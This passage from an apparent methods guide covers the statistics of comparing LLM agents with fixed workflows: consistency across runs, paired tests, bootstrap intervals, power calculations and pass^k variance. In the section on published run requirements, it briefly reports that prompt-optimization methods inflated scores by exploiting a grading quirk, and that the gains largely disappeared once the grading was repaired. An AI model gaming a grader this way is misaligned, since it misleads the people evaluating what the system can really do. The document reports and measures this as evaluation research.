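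In the simulator test, the unstable questions tended to be those where the agent had to make difficult choices about how to navigate the output. This fits the idea that an agent's choices cause variation, although those questions may also differ from the stable ones in other ways.

These percentages depend on the number of runs. A task with p = 0.9 has an 18% chance of mixed results in two runs, 41% in five and 88% in twenty. The share of tasks whose result differs between two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs, is a better basis for comparison because its expected value is 2A for any number of runs. This share was 15% for the baseline agent in the *REFLEX* experiment and an estimated 22% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

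### Same outcome, same tools, same arguments

Consistency can refer to an agent's results or to the steps it takes, a distinction that Rabanser and colleagues also draw. Two runs can use the same tools in the same order but differ in the arguments, or inputs, that the agent gives each tool. For example, a refund agent might call the refund tool in every run but enter different amounts.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured these separately. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times each at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

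Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs' tool sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches email, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, and another skips only the lookup, their similarity is 0.67. For arguments, he divided the number of details two calls share by the number of distinct details across both calls. Two calls that give the same date and time for a meeting but different titles score 0.5.

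The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Fewer than 5% of the final responses matched exactly, so comparing their text would have made the agents look far less consistent than their actions were. When tool sequences diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time.

Yagubyan also checked whether consistent behavior went with correct results. He split the combinations of model and task into two groups by how similar their tool sequences were. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time in the more consistent group and 61.2% in the other. Similarity of arguments had no clear relationship with correctness, and he concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. But the link between tool sequences and correctness is partly a product of his marking scheme, which required agents to call all the necessary tools. An agent that sometimes skipped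 one would lose marks and also get a lower similarity score.

Differences in arguments between runs can be serious in other settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models as medical agents five times on each of 50 tasks, in a benchmark where agents can order tests and drugs. At temperature 0.7, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, placed at least one order on 43 tasks. The orders differed between runs on all 43, and on 28 they differed in a clinical detail such as a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested.

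The pass-or-fail results did not show all of this variation. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed all five times but placed different orders. An agent's outcomes can therefore be perfectly consistent even when its actions are not. Two nearly identical orders can also have different outcomes, if one contains a mistake that fails the check.

Tool-sequence similarity is a poor measure for comparing agents with workflows. A bounded workflow whose program always calls the same tools in the same order scores 1 by design, even if the model fills in the wrong amount half the time. Pass^k avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each trial succeeds.

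### Repeatable and wrong

A model can behave consistently across runs and still be wrong. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs used no more than two different sequences of actions. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 10% of questions were consistent by this standard but had a wrong majority answer. Such cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Claude was more accurate and consistent overall.

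Some of these apparent errors came from the marking. When Mehta checked models' consistent but apparently wrong answers to hard questions, about 30% were correct in substance. One answer gave "Kelly Osbourne" where the answer key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". A strict check can therefore record a consistent success as a consistent failure.

Repeatable errors limit the value of asking an agent the same question several times. Taking the most common answer from three runs improved accuracy by no more than 2 points for any model. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. Their unanimous answers were right 87–88% of the time, but roughly 40–45% of the questions were left without an answer. Agreement made little difference for Gemini 3 Pro, whose unanimous answers were right 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a single run.

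## Comparing two configurations task by task

In a comparison of two arms, uncertainty comes from differences in task difficulty as well as run-to-run noise. If an agent attempts one set of 100 tasks and a workflow attempts another, the workflow may score higher only because its set was easier. A paired design gives every task to both arms and compares their results within each task. A task that is hard for both arms lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

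*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing the arms on the same tasks, rather than giving each arm its own, lowers the variance of the measured difference by 2C/N. N is the number of tasks, and C is the covariance of the two arms' success probabilities, which is positive when the arms tend to succeed on the same tasks.

### One trial per arm: McNemar's test

Suppose an agent and a workflow each make one attempt at the same 100 tasks. The agent passes 70 and the workflow passes 60:

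| | Workflow passes | Workflow fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passes | 52 | 18 |
| Agent fails | 8 | 22 |

Both arms got the same result on 74 tasks, so the agent's 10-point lead comes entirely from the 26 discordant tasks, of which the agent won 18 and the workflow won 8.

McNemar's test uses only those 26 tasks. If the two arms were equally good on average, each discordant task would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of 8 or fewer favoring the workflow would be 0.038. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.076. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance remains a reasonable explanation for the agent's lead. If one of the workflow's eight tasks had gone to the agent instead, the p-value would have been 0.029.

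A quick approximation squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. Here it gives 100/26, or 3.85, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0499. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models, follows a common rule of using the exact test only when there are fewer than 25 discordant results. Under that rule, the agent's lead would count as significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found the same disagreement in a real comparison, where two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions and the p-value was 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. The evidence is almost the same either way, so it would be unwise to base the decision on the threshold.

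A lead of fewer tasks can be stronger evidence than a larger lead if fewer tasks are discordant. *LEAF* (2026) compared two harnesses, programs that connect a language model to a robot. One solved 108 of 120 task instances and the other 101, a lead of seven instances, or 5.8 points. Only nine instances were discordant, and the leader won eight of them, which gives an exact p-value of 0.039. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), one model reviewed either another model's draft answer or an empty placeholder. With the real draft, it answered nine more of the 198 science questions correctly, a lead of 4.5 points, but the difference was not significant. At least 17 questions must have been discordant for the paper's version of McNemar's test to give that result.

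With one trial per arm, many discordant tasks may come from run-to-run noise. In the *REFLEX* experiment, two runs of the same baseline agent had different outcomes on 15 of 100 tasks. McNemar's test allows for this noise but cannot reduce it.

### Several trials per task

When each task is run several times, the analysis uses the difference in pass rate on each task. If the agent passes a task three times out of five and the workflow passes it every time, the difference is −0.4. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared two ways of connecting the same agents to their tools. It averages the trials within each task before averaging over tasks, so every task counts equally even if some have more trials. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the per-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

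The variance splits into task and trial parts, much as it does for a single arm, but now both arms contribute noise. Because they run separately, their noise variances add up. With N tasks and T trials per arm on each task:

variance of the average difference = [D + (A₁ + A₂)/T] / N

D is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the arms, and A₁ and A₂ are each arm's average of p(1 − p). As with a single arm, estimating D means subtracting the noise, here (A₁ + A₂)/T, from the variance of the observed differences.

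Miller's textbook case shows how pairing and repetition work together. Suppose that each arm's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the correlation between the arms is 0.5. On 100 tasks, the standard errors of the difference, in percentage points, are:

| | 1 trial per task | 10 trials per task | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each arm | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
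| Same tasks for both arms | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

With one trial, run-to-run noise outweighs most of what pairing saves. With unlimited trials, pairing halves the variance. (Miller puts the saving at a third in this last case, but the formula gives a half: the variance per task falls from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9.)

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in real results. On the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 6 points without pairing or averaging over many answers. Either method alone reduces it to about 4 points, and using both reduces it to 1 or 2.

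Some experimenters instead reduce repeated trials to a majority vote. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) ran each of 43 tasks three times per condition and counted a task as passed if at least two runs succeeded. The conditions differed on six tasks, all favoring the same format for recorded demonstrations (p = 0.031). A second test, which used all 129 individual results and shuffled the condition labels within each task, gave p = 0.034. The vote made little difference to the result there, but it would be a poor way to compare consistency, because a condition that passes two of three runs gets the same credit as one that passes all three.

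### How much pairing saves

Kotawala measured the benefit of pairing by comparing five language models of similar size on four sets of questions, for a total of 40 comparisons. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed to detect the observed difference by a median factor of 2.15. The factor was between 1.60 and 2.75 for the middle half of the comparisons and ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 overall. Miller recommends pairing and bases his sample-size formula on it, although Kotawala attributes the less efficient, unpaired formula to him.

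Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two arms' results on the same task. In the example with 26 discordant tasks, r is about 0.45, so an unpaired experiment would need about 1.8 times as many tasks for the same precision.

Pairing might help less when comparing an agent with a workflow than it did with Kotawala's models. The agent and workflow share a model, which should make them tend to fail the same tasks, but a workflow that lacks a step will also fail tasks the agent usually passes. In the earlier example, the agent has p = 0.7 on every task and the all-or-nothing workflow passes 65% of them. The workflow's result on a task gives no information about the agent's, so pairing doesn't reduce the standard error. D is 0.2275, and even with unlimited trials the standard error on 100 tasks is 4.8 points, about the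 size of the true 5-point difference, and adding tasks is the only way to reduce the error.

Wang reports that run-to-run noise is usually larger than D when two similar models answer the same questions. Noise exceeded D by an especially wide margin between versions of one model trained on software repairs, where the standard error due to D was about a sixth of the error due to noise. Averaging over five training checkpoints raised the lead of one version over another from 1.7 to 3.5 times its standard error. Repeated runs may help less when comparing an agent with a workflow, because the two differ more in what they can do.

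### An interval for a difference in pass@k or pass^k

A task-level bootstrap estimates how much a difference would vary with another sample of tasks, by drawing repeatedly from the tasks already tested. For pass^k, it works as follows:

1. For each task, estimate pass^k for both arms from all their trials, using the standard estimator, and subtract one estimate from the other.
2. Draw N tasks at random from the N in the experiment, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all. Each task brings all its trials from both arms.
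3. Average the differences over the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The interval runs from the value that cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the averages to the value that cuts off the highest 2.5%.

The steps for pass@k are the same. In the invented refund table, the agentic arm's pass^2 minus the bounded arm's is 0 for returning one item, −0.7 for the two-item exchange, 0.2 for the choice between a return and an exchange, and 0 for the address corrections. The average is −0.125, in favor of the bounded arm. The table is small enough to list all 256 equally likely ways to draw four tasks from the four with replacement, which give a 95% interval from −0.525 to 0.15. The bounded arm's lead in consistency depends on the two-item exchange, since it leads in the 175 draws that include that task and in no others.

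Each task's trials have to stay together when resampling. Drawing individual trials as if they were separate tasks makes the interval too narrow. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared three conditions on 15 tasks with five attempts each, and found that intervals based on attempts were typically about 1.5 times narrower than those based on tasks. For pass^k, redrawing the trials within each task also brings back the upward bias of the plug-in estimate.

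Related tasks may also need to be resampled together. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) built 201 tasks from 47 templates and resampled the templates, since tasks from the same template share a structure. This choice can determine whether the interval for a lead excludes zero. In one of the two domains of *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6-Sol by 16.7 points on pass@3. Resampling tasks gave an interval from 2.8 to 30.6 points, but resampling families of related tasks gave one from −6.7 to 42.9. In the other domain, the lead was 31.0 points and both intervals stayed well above zero. The robot comparison in *LEAF* has the same weakness, because its 120 instances are three versions each of 40 tasks. If the leader's eight wins came from only three tasks, the evidence would be closer to three wins against one, which is too little to establish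 a lead.

Many reports give each arm a separate error bar and leave readers to check whether the bars overlap. This can hide a clear difference, because each bar includes the variation in task difficulty that the two arms share. Milletarì and Kundu report separate and paired standard errors for Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training. On 104 booking tasks, the original passed 53.4% of attempts and the trained version 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The two 95% intervals overlap by about four points, but the paired difference is 9.3 points with a standard error of 1.1.

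However, that 1.1 is almost exactly what run-to-run noise alone would produce over 20 trials per task, so it leaves out D. It shows that the trained version is better on these 104 tasks, but it understates the uncertainty about other booking tasks. Separate bars can also mislead in the opposite direction. If each arm does well where the other does badly, the difference is less certain than the two bars suggest.

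### What pairing cannot remove

Pairing by task cancels difficulty that both configurations share, but not a task's particular suitability for one of them. Kotawala describes two neighboring models on a leaderboard that were 6.6 points apart, with the lead concentrated in certain school and university subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect the difference. Allowing for the grouping by subject raises this to 13,621, more than the 12,032 questions in the test. An agent's lead might similarly depend on how many tasks need a step that the workflow lacks.

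Pairing does not make the tasks representative. In the refund table, the two arms tie on average success, but one of the four tasks is an address correction, where the agent does better. If address corrections were only 2% of a real shop's requests and the other three tasks were equally common, the workflow would lead by about 6 points. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts also "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

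Which configuration does better may also depend on the model. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) gave 849 software proofs to a general coding agent and to a planner that delegates to specialized agents. The planner did far better with o4-mini (41% against 17%), but the general agent did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81% against 67%).

Running the two configurations at different times can bias the comparison. If the workflow runs overnight and the agent runs during the day, when the model service is busier, the agent's score may drop on every task. The per-task differences then all shift in the same direction, and adding tasks narrows the paired interval around the wrong value. Providers also change the models behind their services, which is why Kotawala treats a comparison of commercial models as a snapshot. Running both configurations on each task at about the same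 time, in random order, makes such changes affect both alike.

A null test can reveal some of these faults. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must come from noise or the procedure. An experimenter could likewise run the workflow twice, once as itself and once in place of the agent, and check that the analysis finds no difference.

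### Three customer-service workflows and a lead that vanished

In experiments with more than two arms, luck usually accounts for part of the top-scoring arm's lead. One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, adjusted its p-values for 12 comparisons between systems. Another remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and test it on a fresh set.

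Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, did this with 80 tasks from τ-bench. They compared three ways of running the same model:

- ReAct is a free loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- Plan + Verifier adds a planning step, and a model checks the agent's actions.
- Confirmation Gate requires approval before actions that the designers marked as irreversible.

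In the second and third arms, the added steps limit the agent, but the model still chooses its tools, so neither arm is a fully bounded configuration. Xu and colleagues ran every task twice in each arm, for 480 trials per model. They used 40 tasks to pick a winner (discovery) and kept the other 40 to test it (confirmation).

With Qwen3-8B, Plan + Verifier beat ReAct by 3.75 points in discovery, or three more successes in 80 trials. The published totals imply that Confirmation Gate gained the same amount, so the discovery results favored neither of the two. On the confirmation tasks, Plan + Verifier tied with ReAct, and Confirmation Gate was 2.5 points behind them.

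Planning and verification may still help. The standard error of the confirmation result was 7.9 points, so an ordinary 95% interval runs from about −15.5 to 15.5 points. Xu and colleagues set a stricter standard because they were testing ten claims together. To meet it, Plan + Verifier would have needed to lead by more than 19.5 points, which means roughly doubling ReAct's overall success rate of 18.75%. If its true advantage were 10 points, the test would have confirmed it only about 12% of the time.

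Part of the reason is that the tasks were too hard for the model. All three arms failed in 104 of the 160 combinations of task and repetition, so those combinations could not show a difference between them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and say that the next study needs new tasks.

Xu and colleagues also searched for types of task on which the winner's advantage weakened, but this search had even less chance of success. In the most extreme case, giving some tasks more weight than others left the equivalent of about 20 equally weighted tasks. In simulations of that size, their methods detected a ten-point disadvantage only 4% to 11% of the time. The rules for picking out such tasks were also unstable. When they resampled the discovery tasks, the best rule scored 0.37 for stability, below the required 0.60.

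With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a different arm, Confirmation Gate, won in discovery. It led ReAct by 2.5 points in confirmation, with a standard error of 3.9 points, so this lead was not confirmed either. The second experiment changed the model but used the same 80 tasks.

The second model's results also show why a paired analysis has to keep every trial. Over 160 trials each, Plan + Verifier had 18 successes and ReAct had 19. The verifier's rejections ended 52 of Plan + Verifier's trials, which is the main reason it finished only 76 while ReAct finished 118. Among finished trials, Plan + Verifier had the higher success rate, 23.7% against 16.1%, but the two configurations finished different tasks.

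## How many tasks and trials are needed to detect a difference

An experiment's power is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size, and experimenters usually plan for 80%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference detectable with that power is 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to reach significance 80% of the time. Xu, Sun and colleagues' comparison of customer-service designs had a standard error of 7.9 points, so even at the 5% level it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more.

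The number of tasks and trials needed to reduce the standard error depends on whether the difference describes only the benchmark's tasks or similar tasks in general, because more trials reduce only part of the uncertainty about similar tasks.

### The difference on one fixed benchmark

If only the benchmark's own tasks matter, all the uncertainty comes from run-to-run variance. Write σ for the standard deviation of the score from one run of the whole benchmark, and n for the number of runs per arm. Each arm's average score has variance σ²/n, so the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Setting the difference Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

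n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to their repeated runs of coding agents, where the median σ was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 15.7 × (1.5/2)² = 8.8, or nine runs per arm. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the result to 35.3, or 36 runs. Detecting a 1-point difference would take eight runs at the lowest standard deviation they observed (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8 points). Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the requirement for a 2-point difference at the median σ from nine runs to 15.

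Each run covers 500 problems, so nine runs are 4,500 trials per arm. A benchmark of 100 similar problems would have a σ of about 3.4 points and need 45 runs, also 4,500 trials. For a fixed benchmark, the total number of trials determines the precision, however few tasks there are.

The formula assumes that σ is known. This is a problem for large differences, which require very few runs. Detecting a 5-point difference takes only two runs per arm, and two scores give a poor estimate of σ. The share of the 500 individual problems whose result changed between the two runs gives a better one.

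### The difference on tasks like these

For similar tasks in general, the paired variance formula applies, with D for the variance across tasks of the true difference between the arms and A₁ and A₂ for each arm's average p(1 − p). With T trials per arm on each task, the required number of tasks is:

N = 7.85 × [D + (A₁ + A₂)/T] / Δ²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before 2.8 was rounded. Suppose the experimenter wants to detect an average difference of 5 percentage points, the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 across tasks (so D is 0.0625), and p(1 − p) averages 0.12 in each arm. With one trial per task in each arm, the bracketed term is 0.0625 + 0.24 = 0.3025, and N is 950. The last column of the table assumes that a new task costs $50 to write and check, and that one trial in each arm costs $2 in total.

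| Trials per task in each arm | Tasks needed | Trials per arm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 | $49,400 |
| 5 | 347 | 1,735 | $20,820 |
| 10 | 272 | 2,720 | $19,040 |
| 20 | 234 | 4,680 | $21,060 |
| Unlimited | 197 | | |

If plenty of tasks already exist, the experimenter should run each one once, because that takes the fewest trials. Repeated trials are useful when tasks are expensive or scarce. The number of trials per task that minimizes total cost is √(r(A₁ + A₂)/D), where r is the cost of a task divided by the cost of a pair of trials. Here that is √(3.84 × 25), or about ten, though five or twenty would raise the total cost by only about 10%.

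Adding trials cannot make up for having too few tasks. With 100 tasks and these variances, the smallest detectable difference is 7 points even if every p is known exactly. It may be even larger when comparing agents with workflows, because they can be good at different tasks. For the earlier agent with p = 0.7 and the all-or-nothing workflow, D is 0.2275, and detecting a 5-point difference requires at least 714 tasks.

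*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that 157 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point improvement 80% of the time, using the exact test on discordant tasks from single trials. The number is this low because the calculation assumes that the change truly fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none. With 60 tasks, the test would detect the same change 7.9% of the time. Six discordant tasks that all favor the same arm give a p-value of 0.031, while five give 0.063, so a significant result needs at least six, which is a 10-point lead on 60 tasks. In the worked example, about 30% of tasks would be discordant on a single trial, with 18% favoring the better arm and 13% the other. Most of the 950 tasks are needed to distinguish those two shares.

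D and the two A's have to come from a small pilot experiment, and it is easy to plan the number of results instead of the number of tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used a pilot to calculate how many pairs of results it needed, then reached that number by running 36 tasks 13 times each. Results from the same task resemble each other, so the variance was between 2.4 and 12.4 times what independent pairs would have given, and the 468 pairs carried as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. The paper acknowledges that its planned power no longer applies and that adding tasks would have increased power, while adding repeats would not. For one model, an effect of 27.6 points was below the smallest detectable difference of 34.9 points.

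### Why pass^k needs more than k trials

Everything so far concerns pass@1. The standard estimate of pass^k for a single task has a different variance, which Milletarì and Kundu derive exactly. With n trials and success probability p:

variance = Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

The estimate averages over all groups of k trials, and two groups may share trials. The square bracket is the probability that two randomly drawn groups share exactly r trials. Such a pair contains 2k − r different trials, so both groups pass with probability p^(2k − r), compared with p^(2k) if they shared none. The difference is the extra uncertainty from counting the same trials twice. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance of the pass@k estimate.

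When n = k, the formula reduces to p^k(1 − p^k), the variance of a single yes-or-no result. Extra trials help quickly at first, because they create many new groups with less overlap. For a task with p = 0.8, the standard deviations are:

| Trials (n) | Estimate of pass^3 (true value 0.512) | Estimate of pass^8 (true value 0.168) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
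| 40 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With 20 trials, the typical error is a third of the true value for pass^3 and as large as the true value for pass^8. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of text-generating models, recommends two to four times k samples for a stable pass@k. This works for an average over many tasks. For one task with p = 0.8, even 32 trials leave a standard deviation of 0.13 in pass^8, which is too imprecise to identify which tasks an arm handles reliably.

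A comparison on pass^k can still need fewer tasks than one on pass@1, because the arms may differ by much more. The agent with p = 0.7 leads the all-or-nothing workflow by 5 points on pass@1, trails it by 31 points on pass^3 and leads it by 32 points on pass@3. With three trials per task, detecting the difference takes about 930 tasks for pass@1, about 40 for pass^3 and about 20 for pass@3. An experiment could therefore be large enough to show that the arms rank in opposite orders on pass^3 and pass@3, but far too small to show which arm is better on average.

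The advantage shrinks for more realistic arms. In the earlier example of an agent whose p is either 0.9 or 0.5, the difference in pass^3 is 16 points. Detecting it takes about 160 tasks if the tasks the workflow doesn't cover are unrelated to the ones the agent fails more often.

### Three hundred runs without a failure

Demonstrating high reliability takes many trials, even for one arm. By the earlier calculation for a perfect record, evidence that an arm succeeds at a task at least 99% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials. Evidence for 99.9% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

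By the same calculation, supporting a pass^k of at least 0.9 (p^k ≥ 0.9) takes about 28 failure-free trials for every unit of k: 86 trials for pass^3, 228 for pass^8 (far more than eight successes in a row) and 569 for pass^20.

An arm also has to be much better than 99% to have a good chance of passing such a test. One with p = 0.99 would succeed on all 299 trials only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, p has to be about 0.9993. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the arm falls short of 99%.

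These counts assume the trials are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs can share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template. The arm described earlier, which fails only on busy days, could complete all 300 trials on a quiet day even though its overall success rate is 80%. Also, 300 attempts at one refund without a failure support a claim only about that refund. A claim about pass@1 for refunds in general needs 300 different refunds, drawn at random from real requests.

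### Why published requirements range from five runs to 181

Recent studies recommend very different numbers of runs, mostly because they look for differences of different sizes against different kinds of noise.

The lowest figure comes from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that about five runs are enough to compare configurations, even though single runs were unreliable. The researchers had a coding agent operate specialist scientific models and varied five settings, including the information in the prompt, the time limit and the language model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. Of these combinations, 42% finished in some runs but not in others.

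Wiedmann and colleagues use the intraclass correlation as their criterion, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between configurations. Among genuine attempts at the task, it was 0.46 for a single run, and the standard formula for averaging gives 0.81 for five runs. Five runs are therefore enough to rank a varied collection of configurations in roughly the correct order. The correlation doesn't measure the power to detect a difference between any particular pair, and they acknowledge that the interval around one configuration's average remains wide.

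Their collection was also unusually varied. Average scores at the least and most helpful levels of information differed by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Detecting a gap that large would take five to eight runs per arm, while detecting a gap of half a standard deviation would take 63. Each level of information also appears in 108 combinations, so it has 540 planned runs per task, an advantage that an experiment with only two arms lacks.

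In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) looked for smaller differences. Coding agents were asked to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the resulting program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. In the main study, three agents each ran 52 times with each of two language models. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while repeated runs of one pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107.

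They used the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues, with 15.7 rounded to 16, and calculated that detecting the widest gap between any two pairings would take about 20 runs per arm. Detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same language model, which was 0.0053, would take about 66 runs per arm. With only three runs each, the weaker of two pairings on the same model would come out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. In a follow-up with a larger model, the number of runs needed per arm ranged from 21 to 113.

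Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that they picked the widest gaps after seeing the results, which makes these counts smaller than they should be. They advise planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. The counts also apply to a single task, so they don't account for how the agents would compare on other tasks.

The figure of 181 comes from *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which studies methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, notes or surrounding program and keeping the versions that score higher. Running such a method twice produces two different agents. The variance of a method's score is therefore σ² + τ², where σ² comes from noise in testing one finished agent and τ² from differences in quality between the agents the method produces. The paper's formula is the earlier one with this sum in place of σ².

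In nine earlier papers, the proposed method beat its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about five runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A quarter of the published margins were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point difference on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs of each method. None of the 171 published results included a variance estimate. With one run per method, the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench would rank first 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

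The extra variance τ² matters for agents and workflows too. A workflow is one of many that programmers could have written for the same job. Running it a hundred times measures that workflow precisely, but a claim about workflows in general requires testing several, preferably written by different people.

A large, easily detected difference can still be misleading. Zeng and colleagues examined cases where such methods had gained more than 3 points and found that adding a single sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the grading, such as a required answer format. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8 once they repaired the grading, whereas more runs with the original grading would only have confirmed the gains.

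Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, planned their experiment as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend. They studied whether the tests that a coding agent runs on its own repair provide any evidence about the bug. In one arm, they told the agent whether its passing test would also have passed on the original, faulty code. In another, they gave it only a general reminder to check. They measured how often an agent submitted a repair when none of its passing tests could have detected the bug.

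Before starting, the researchers decided that 10 points was the smallest effect worth acting on. In simulations based on a pilot, 110 tasks with two trials per arm on each gave 96.2% power to detect an effect of that size. For 5 points, the chance of detecting effects on both this outcome and a related one was only 28.8%. The observed reduction was 7.8 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 12.9, so there is clearly an effect, but it may or may not reach 10 points.

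Their requirement is low partly because 10 points is a large effect and partly because their outcome varied less than many success rates do. With the variances in the worked example above, 110 tasks and two trials would detect a 10-point difference only 69% of the time.

### Bayesian ranking with few trials

When trials are scarce, a Bayesian analysis can still give a sensible measure of uncertainty. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before any trials, and updates it with the results. Under a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, c passes in n trials give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Five passes in five trials give 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.12, whereas the ordinary formulas give 1 with a standard error of zero.

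*Don't Pass@k* ranks models by averaging these estimates over the tasks. It proves that, with a uniform prior, this ranking always matches the ranking by average success rate. It also gives a probability that the ranking of two models is right, calculated from the difference between their averages divided by their combined standard deviation. A ratio of 1.645 corresponds to a probability of 95%.

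Ranking two models with similar success rates still takes many trials. Two simulated models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on a set of 30 questions. With 80 trials per question, the ranking was right 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 trials per question. That standard is looser than 80% power in a two-sided test, which would take about 580. Both trial counts apply only to those 30 questions.

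*Don't Pass@k* reports that rankings by average success settle faster than rankings by pass@k or pass^k. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the average settled after about 27 trials and the best version of pass@k after about 49. However, the paper measures how many trials each metric needs to reproduce the ranking by average success after 80 trials. Pass@k and pass^k measure something else and can produce a different ranking, which explains part of their apparent slowness. The result is a good reason to use the average for ranking average success, but not for a job where retries have no downside or one failure would be disastrous.

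The prior matters far more for these two metrics than for the average. Under the uniform prior, five passes in five trials give an expected pass^8 of 0.43, which is suitably cautious. But five failures in five trials give an expected pass@8 of 0.57, which is far too high for a workflow that lacks a necessary step.

*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) instead estimates the prior from the results on all the tasks. If most tasks are nearly always passed or nearly always failed, five failures on a task are strong evidence that its p is close to zero. In a comparison of an agent with a workflow, each arm should have its own prior. A shared prior would pull both arms toward the same spread of success probabilities, and the gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on that spread.

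Results from an earlier version of a model can also serve as a prior. In simulations for *Don't Pass@k*, this improved rankings when the new version had only a few trials, but a prior based on 16 earlier trials per question eventually made them worse. Using an old agent's results as a prior for a new workflow would be riskier, because the two may fail on different tasks.

### Showing that one arm is no worse

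Sometimes the question is whether one arm is good enough to replace another. A company might prefer a workflow to an agent because it is cheaper and easier to audit, provided it doesn't succeed much less often. A nonsignificant difference is no evidence that the workflow is good enough, because small experiments rarely produce significant differences.

A non-inferiority test checks whether the workflow's success rate is no more than an acceptable margin below the agent's. The experimenter first sets the margin, then calculates the usual paired 95% interval for the workflow's success rate minus the agent's. The workflow passes if the lower end of the interval is above minus the margin. Xu and Wu did not run this test, but their results can illustrate it. The agent's repair rate was 0.5 percentage points higher with feedback on its tests than with the reminder, with an interval from −3.7 to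 4.7. Feedback would pass with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3.

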